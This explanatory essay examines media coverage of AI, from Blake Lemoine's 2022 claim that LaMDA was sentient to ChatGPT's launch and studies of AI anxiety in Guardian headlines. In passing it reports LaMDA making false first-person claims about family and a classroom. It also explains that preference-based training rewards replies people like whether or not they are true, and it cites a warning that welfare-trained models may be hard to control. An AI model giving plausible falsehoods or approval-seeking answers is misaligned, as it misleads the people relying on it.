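Most AI researchers who commented made a broader objection. LaMDA learned from human conversation, and people constantly talk about their fears and joys, so it would produce such statements whether or not it felt anything. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Lemoine's claim "nonsense on stilts". In terms of probability, the odds that LaMDA is sentient after reading the transcript equal the odds before reading it, multiplied by this ratio:

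P(statements | sentient) ÷ P(statements | not sentient)

If a program trained on human conversation has a 90 per cent chance of producing the statements whether or not it is sentient, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the statements do not change the odds that it is sentient. For the same reason, the first-person promises in the GPT-3 article are not evidence.

The transcript supports the objection. LaMDA said that time with "friends and family" gave it joy and described meditation as sitting quietly for a while each day, though it had no family and could not sit. It had previously claimed to have been in a classroom, and Lemoine asked why it made such claims. LaMDA replied that it was trying to empathise, but that answer may also be just a plausible continuation of the conversation.

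A ratio of 1 does not lower the odds either, so the objection removes LaMDA's statements as evidence for sentience without showing that LaMDA felt nothing. That conclusion needs a further argument about what produces feelings. The Conversation offers one based on John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese follows rules for handling Chinese symbols, and his answers convince people outside the room that he understands the language. LaMDA also manipulates symbols, so on this view it almost certainly has no inner life. Many philosophers reject Searle's argument, some because the man and his rules together might understand what the man alone does not. The Conversation also accepts that a conscious machine is possible and would struggle to prove that it was conscious.

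In 2022, inspecting the program could not easily settle whether LaMDA was sentient. LaMDA claimed that its code contained variables for its emotions, and Lemoine replied that some of its billions of parameters might correspond to feelings, but nobody knew how to find them. Experts were also less united than the reaction to Lemoine suggested. In February 2022 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had tweeted that large language models may be "slightly conscious".

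The dispute has since reached company policy. Business Standard reported in October 2026, in *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, that the AI company Anthropic was banning "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, although it is highly uncertain whether they have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because models trained to believe that their welfare matters would be very hard to control.

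### What the Guardian took from the Washington Post

According to Futurism, the Post reported Lemoine's story first, and other large outlets followed. The Guardian credited the Post when it described a message about LaMDA that Lemoine had sent to a Google mailing list before his suspension, according to GAMINGbible (2022).

*LaMD sentient*, a summary in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star, is the only clue to what the Guardian added. It attributes to the Guardian the view that the suspension had "cast new light" on AI's capabilities and the secrecy around it. The point about secrecy was reasonable, because the public could not use LaMDA and Google had suspended a man for talking about it. The suspension revealed much less about capabilities, because sharing confidential information would have been a breach whatever LaMDA could do.

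Neither description shows whether the Guardian interviewed Lemoine or how much room it gave to the researchers who thought he was wrong, so we cannot tell whether the Guardian added any facts to the Post's report.

### Sentience and present harms

Lemoine linked his case to Gebru's. In his Medium post about the suspension, he compared himself with Mitchell and other former members of Google's AI ethics group whom the company had dismissed after they raised concerns. Kahn thought the earlier dismissals had made Lemoine's suspension bigger news.

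Gebru argued, according to NPR, that the controversy over sentience drew attention away from the harm AI systems can do to people and society. Ethics was the least common of the six frames that Zai and colleagues counted in a period covering both cases, but their figures cannot show whether stories about sentience displaced coverage of ethics. The controversy also gave critics of language models a chance to make their arguments. Kahn used it to explain why companies should tell people when they are talking to software, and Bender used it to criticise OpenAI's talk of human-like AI.

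Lemoine's evidence gives Gebru's complaint some support. His job was to look for prejudice in LaMDA, and he said he had found it. LaMDA suggested going for fried chicken and waffles when asked to imitate a Black man from Georgia, and replied that Muslims were more violent than Christians when asked about religious groups. Prater reported these examples, which came from an interview Lemoine had given to Business Insider, on 31 July, seven weeks after the Post's story about sentience. Google responded that LaMDA had been through 11 ethics reviews.

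## The launch of ChatGPT and the rise in coverage

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on Wednesday 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", free to use while the company gathered feedback. OpenAI (2022) said the program could answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge false premises and refuse improper requests. One sample question was about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, replied that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506, then described how he might have reacted to the country.

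OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, the successors to GPT-3. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. The trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which replies people would prefer. Reward models of this kind usually give each reply a score, r, and estimate the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B as:

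1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88 per cent. In the last step, OpenAI adjusted the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scored highly.

This procedure rewards replies that people like, whether or not the replies are true. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and that this stage of training had no source of truth to check them against. The company also said that trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, which made ChatGPT wordy. The same preference may have helped ChatGPT write passable essays.

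### Open to anyone

When OpenAI (2020) first offered GPT-3, it reviewed every proposed application before letting it go live. OpenAI (2021) continued these reviews after dropping the waiting list, and aimed the wider release at developers.

Google was more cautious with LaMDA. Its test app, AI Test Kitchen, started with "small groups of users in the U.S.", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022), and Google (2022) extended it to New Zealand in October. The app's three demonstrations let users name a place and explore it in imagination, have a goal broken into smaller tasks, or chat about dogs "and only dogs". These limits left users little chance of repeating Lemoine's conversation about the soul.

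ChatGPT had no waiting list and no set topics, although it refused some requests. It reached a million users within five days (Rudolph, Tan and Tan, *ChatGPT*, 2023). It was also easier to use. According to an article on a University of Sydney site, ChatGPT, unlike GPT-3, was optimised for conversation and answering questions. A user could ask for an essay without writing an opening for the program to continue.

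Readers could now test a newspaper's description of a language model by typing in the same question, though the answer could vary from one attempt to the next.

### The first weeks and the headline of 4 December

ChatGPT's launch was fairly quiet. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* called the program an "early demo", and *On the Educational Impact of ChatGPT* (2023) says the launch went unnoticed until astonished users filled the media with their reactions.

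The GDELT Project, which monitors online news around the world, recorded a similar delay in *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search*. Mentions of ChatGPT began on 30 November and rose sharply from 4 December. They then held steady until 4 January, when they started to climb almost in a straight line. Online searches followed nearly the same path but lacked the 7 December peak in news coverage.

Hern's article "AI bot ChatGPT stuns academics with essay-writing skills and usability" also dates from 4 December, according to a reading list from Stony Brook University Libraries. The list gives only the title, author and date, and no independent account of the text was found, so the article's content remains unchecked.

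Hern's article and the rise in coverage may share a date because Hern and other journalists were all responding to the same excitement. Hundreds of thousands of people were trying ChatGPT that weekend. The shared date is no evidence that Hern's article caused the rise, since GDELT counts online news worldwide and a single Guardian article is a tiny part of that.

The headline leads with academics' reaction and presents ChatGPT mainly as a writer of essays. "Usability" is an odd word for a headline but a good choice, since ease of use was a large part of what was new. The headline does not mention that ChatGPT could give false answers, which OpenAI had already disclosed. It also contains no threat, whereas in the headline of its 2020 GPT-3 article, the Guardian asked readers if they were scared yet.

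The reaction described by "stuns academics" was real, though the phrase doesn't indicate how many academics shared it. The University of Sydney article, whose author teaches there, reports that ChatGPT correctly answered undergraduate and postgraduate exam questions, and that other academics had similar results. Scharth (2022) also put writing first in *The ChatGPT chatbot is blowing people away with its writing skills*, published on 8 December. Four days later, Graham (2022) asked readers of the journal Nature in *Daily briefing* whether ChatGPT would kill the essay assignment.

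Other early reactions were much more excited than Hern's headline, even though it included the word "stuns". Rudolph and colleagues quote one writer who called ChatGPT "scary-good, crazy-fun", and Elon Musk, who said that "dangerously strong AI" was not far off. The New York Times noted that early fans tweeted as if the program were "some mix of software and sorcery".

### Critics of the coverage

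For CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism reviewed the first six months of coverage and interviewed academics and journalists. They date the main increase in online news to January and February 2023, when BuzzFeed said it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and Google announced a rival, Bard. GDELT's data show a first sharp rise in early December 2022, but the two accounts are compatible because that rise looks small beside what followed.

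Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute described a hype cycle in which a new technology arrives with large promises, coverage splits into predictions of apocalypse and utopia, and after some months reporters turn to its actual effects. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, complained that coverage "tends to be led by what the companies say" the technology will do.

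Vincent's criticism applies less well to the launch itself. OpenAI promised little in its announcement and listed the program's main faults, so even a reporter who relied only on the announcement would have known that ChatGPT made things up. The grander claims came largely from users, though Vincent pointed out that company executives also made some on social media.

Jenna Burrell, research director at the institute Data & Society, objected to stories that credited a tool with thinking, knowing and innovating. She thought talk of sentience distracted from the money and power going to the few people who owned the technology. Nick Diakopoulos of Northwestern University called the result "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI" and wanted more reporting on how the programs predict words.

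Paris Martineau, a technology reporter at The Information, was the only working journalist to reply. She agreed that there was a hype cycle but blamed the state of the industry. Advertising revenue had collapsed, newsrooms had shrunk and editors needed traffic from search engines, so few reporters had time for careful work. Her account explains poor coverage without defending it, and it implies that papers with more staff had less excuse. She also suggested that newsrooms add rules to their style guides, such as a ban on describing chatbots as if they were human. None of the criticisms mentions the Guardian by name.

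### The Guardian's headlines before and after

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, give figures for the Guardian. They collected 1,682 online headlines about AI from ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of Britain, the United States, Spain, France and Germany. The headlines date from 1 June 2022 to 31 May 2023, six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch.

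The Guardian published 54 of these headlines in the first six months and about 266 in the second, 4.93 times as many. The total for all ten papers grew slightly faster, from 273 to 1,409, and the New York Times increased its output more than tenfold. The Guardian was therefore already covering AI fairly steadily when ChatGPT appeared.

Only one of the six months after launch, December, falls in 2022, so most of the "after" figures are from 2023. The monthly total for the ten papers rose every month from November to May, so December had the lowest total of the six.

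Sanguinetti and Palomo also wanted to measure "AI anxiety", the unease that news creates when it portrays AI as an alien, autonomous force that nobody understands. They scored each headline on features they associated with this unease, including AI as the grammatical subject, verbs that normally describe people, references to the future, questions, pronouns and mentions of dangers. A headline also scored higher if it named few people, places or organisations, or if it was easy to read, which they linked to clickbait.

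The final index uses nine variables. Sanguinetti and Palomo put them on a common scale and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the variables that varies most across the headlines, then further sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. They kept three of these sums, added them and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 10.

The Guardian had one of the three highest scores over the whole year, along with the Manchester Evening News and the New York Times. Sanguinetti and Palomo attribute the Guardian's score to its international readership and need for clicks. The Guardian ran more critical opinion pieces by well-known names than La Voz de Galicia, the Spanish regional paper with the lowest score. It also asked more questions, addressed the reader more often and tied fewer stories to a particular place. Some of these habits have little to do with fear, so a clearly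 worded headline about AI in general can score as more anxious than a poorly worded one about a local hospital.

After the launch, the Guardian's score fell by 6.23 per cent. The score for the five national papers together fell by 6.82 per cent, while the score for the regional papers rose by 61.41 per cent. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newsrooms with experience of AI coped better with the sudden demand for stories.

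The Guardian's average headline score fell by 6.23 per cent, which is too small a change to support much of a conclusion. If the standard deviation of individual headline scores were half their average, then with 54 headlines before and about 266 after, the standard error of the difference would be about 7.5 per cent of the average, so a fall of this size could easily be chance.

The index is only modestly reliable. Sanguinetti and Palomo report a McDonald's omega of 0.587, after dropping five other variables to raise it. Omega estimates how much of the variation in a combined score comes from something that all its parts share, so about 41 per cent of the variation here would come from noise or from features specific to single variables. Researchers often look for an omega of at least 0.7. A low value is less surprising in an index that deliberately combines several things, but it makes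 small changes in the total hard to interpret.

The period before the launch was also an unusual baseline. It began ten days before the Washington Post's report on Lemoine and included the excitement over image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. Headlines about a sentient chatbot would probably score high for anxiety, so the later fall in the Guardian's anxiety score may be partly due to that story ending.

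### More danger on 18 websites

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied full articles over almost the same 12 months. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites, including the Guardian, the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. They report in their abstract that media attention rose tenfold, but their monthly averages rose from 132 to 842 articles, a little over sixfold. The sixfold figure is more reliable because six months at each average gives 5,844 articles, almost exactly the size of the dataset.

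Ryazanov and colleagues then used software to label semantic frames in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. In linguistics, a semantic frame is the situation that a word brings to mind, including the roles in it. "Warning", for instance, brings to mind a speaker and a topic. These frames differ from the news frames in other studies. The researchers picked out the frames connected with danger, and two people read 200 sentences containing such frames from each half of the year.

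| Measure, all 18 sites | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with at least one danger-related frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger-related frames as a share of all frames | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Sampled danger-related sentences with AI as the source of danger, first reader | 35% | 64% |
| The same, second reader | 31% | 67.5% |
| Sentences that give AI a human role such as thinker or speaker | 3.22% | 2.33% |

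Among the sampled sentences about danger, the share that presented AI as the source rose from about a third to about two thirds. In the others, AI was either a remedy for some danger or had no clear part in it. The share of articles that mentioned danger at all grew much less.

Ryazanov and colleagues link the increase partly to specific misuse, such as email fraud and cheating in exams, and partly to vague references to "AI risks", which roughly doubled in the sample. They do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change. Other events in the spring of 2023 probably contributed, including Musk's call for a six-month pause in AI development and warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

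These results don't contradict the fall in the Guardian's anxiety score. The Guardian was only one of the 18 sites, and Ryazanov and colleagues published no separate danger figures for it. The mix of sites also changed. Only about 1 per cent of Fox News's articles in the dataset came from the first six months, and the five Indian sites had published very little on AI before the launch. The pooled figures could therefore have become more alarming even if no single site changed its tone.

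The studies also used different texts and measures. Sanguinetti and Palomo scored headlines, while Ryazanov and colleagues sampled sentences from whole articles. Danger was one of nine variables in the anxiety index, so a newspaper could mention more dangers and still score lower if the other variables changed. In Sanguinetti and Palomo's own data, negative sentiment in headlines rose by 58.84 per cent across the ten newspapers after the launch, but the national newspapers' anxiety score fell.

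The Guardian ran nearly five times as many headlines, and their average score was only 6 per cent lower, so a regular reader must have seen many more anxious headlines in total. Ryazanov and colleagues make the same point about human-like descriptions of AI, which rose in number from 190 to 1,011 even though they made up a smaller share of sentences.

### Inevitable and revolutionary

Research on other newspapers only partly supports the charge of hype. João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. They found both fascination with ChatGPT and considerable doubt, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. Reporters in all three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.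 The common theme was "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI will certainly transform society, though nobody knows how.

Magalhães still faults the journalists, because he thinks presenting AI as inevitable served the interests of large technology companies. He would have given more space to people who want to resist the technology. His objection applies to alarming stories as much as to enthusiastic ones, since a warning that AI will take everyone's job also presents it as inevitable. A score for anxiety or danger would not measure this assumption. The Guardian was not among the three newspapers, so it is unknown whether it wrote about AI in the same way.

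Graves-Sandriman (2026) examined 240 British newspaper articles on generative AI (programs that produce text, images or sound) in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*. She read 20 closely to identify themes, searched all 240 for related words, and checked each match in context. Words presenting the technology as revolutionary appeared in 63.8 per cent of articles, and words presenting it as mainstream in 33.3 per cent. Ease of use, which Hern's headline had stressed, came up in 23.3 per cent, and descriptions of the technology as human-like in 14.6 per cent.

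The articles contained more positive than negative words but mentioned concerns much more often than benefits. The two main concerns were misinformation and a threat to human existence. Magalhães and Smit found a similar combination abroad, but Graves-Sandriman views it more favourably than they do. She considers the attention to both benefits and risks a good sign for British journalism, though she notes that words such as "revolutionary" help the companies that sell the technology.

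Graves-Sandriman gives no separate result for the Guardian. She searched for "generative AI" and similar phrases in headlines and opening passages, which would have missed many articles that used only the name "ChatGPT". The earliest article in her sample dates from 13 March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT's launch.
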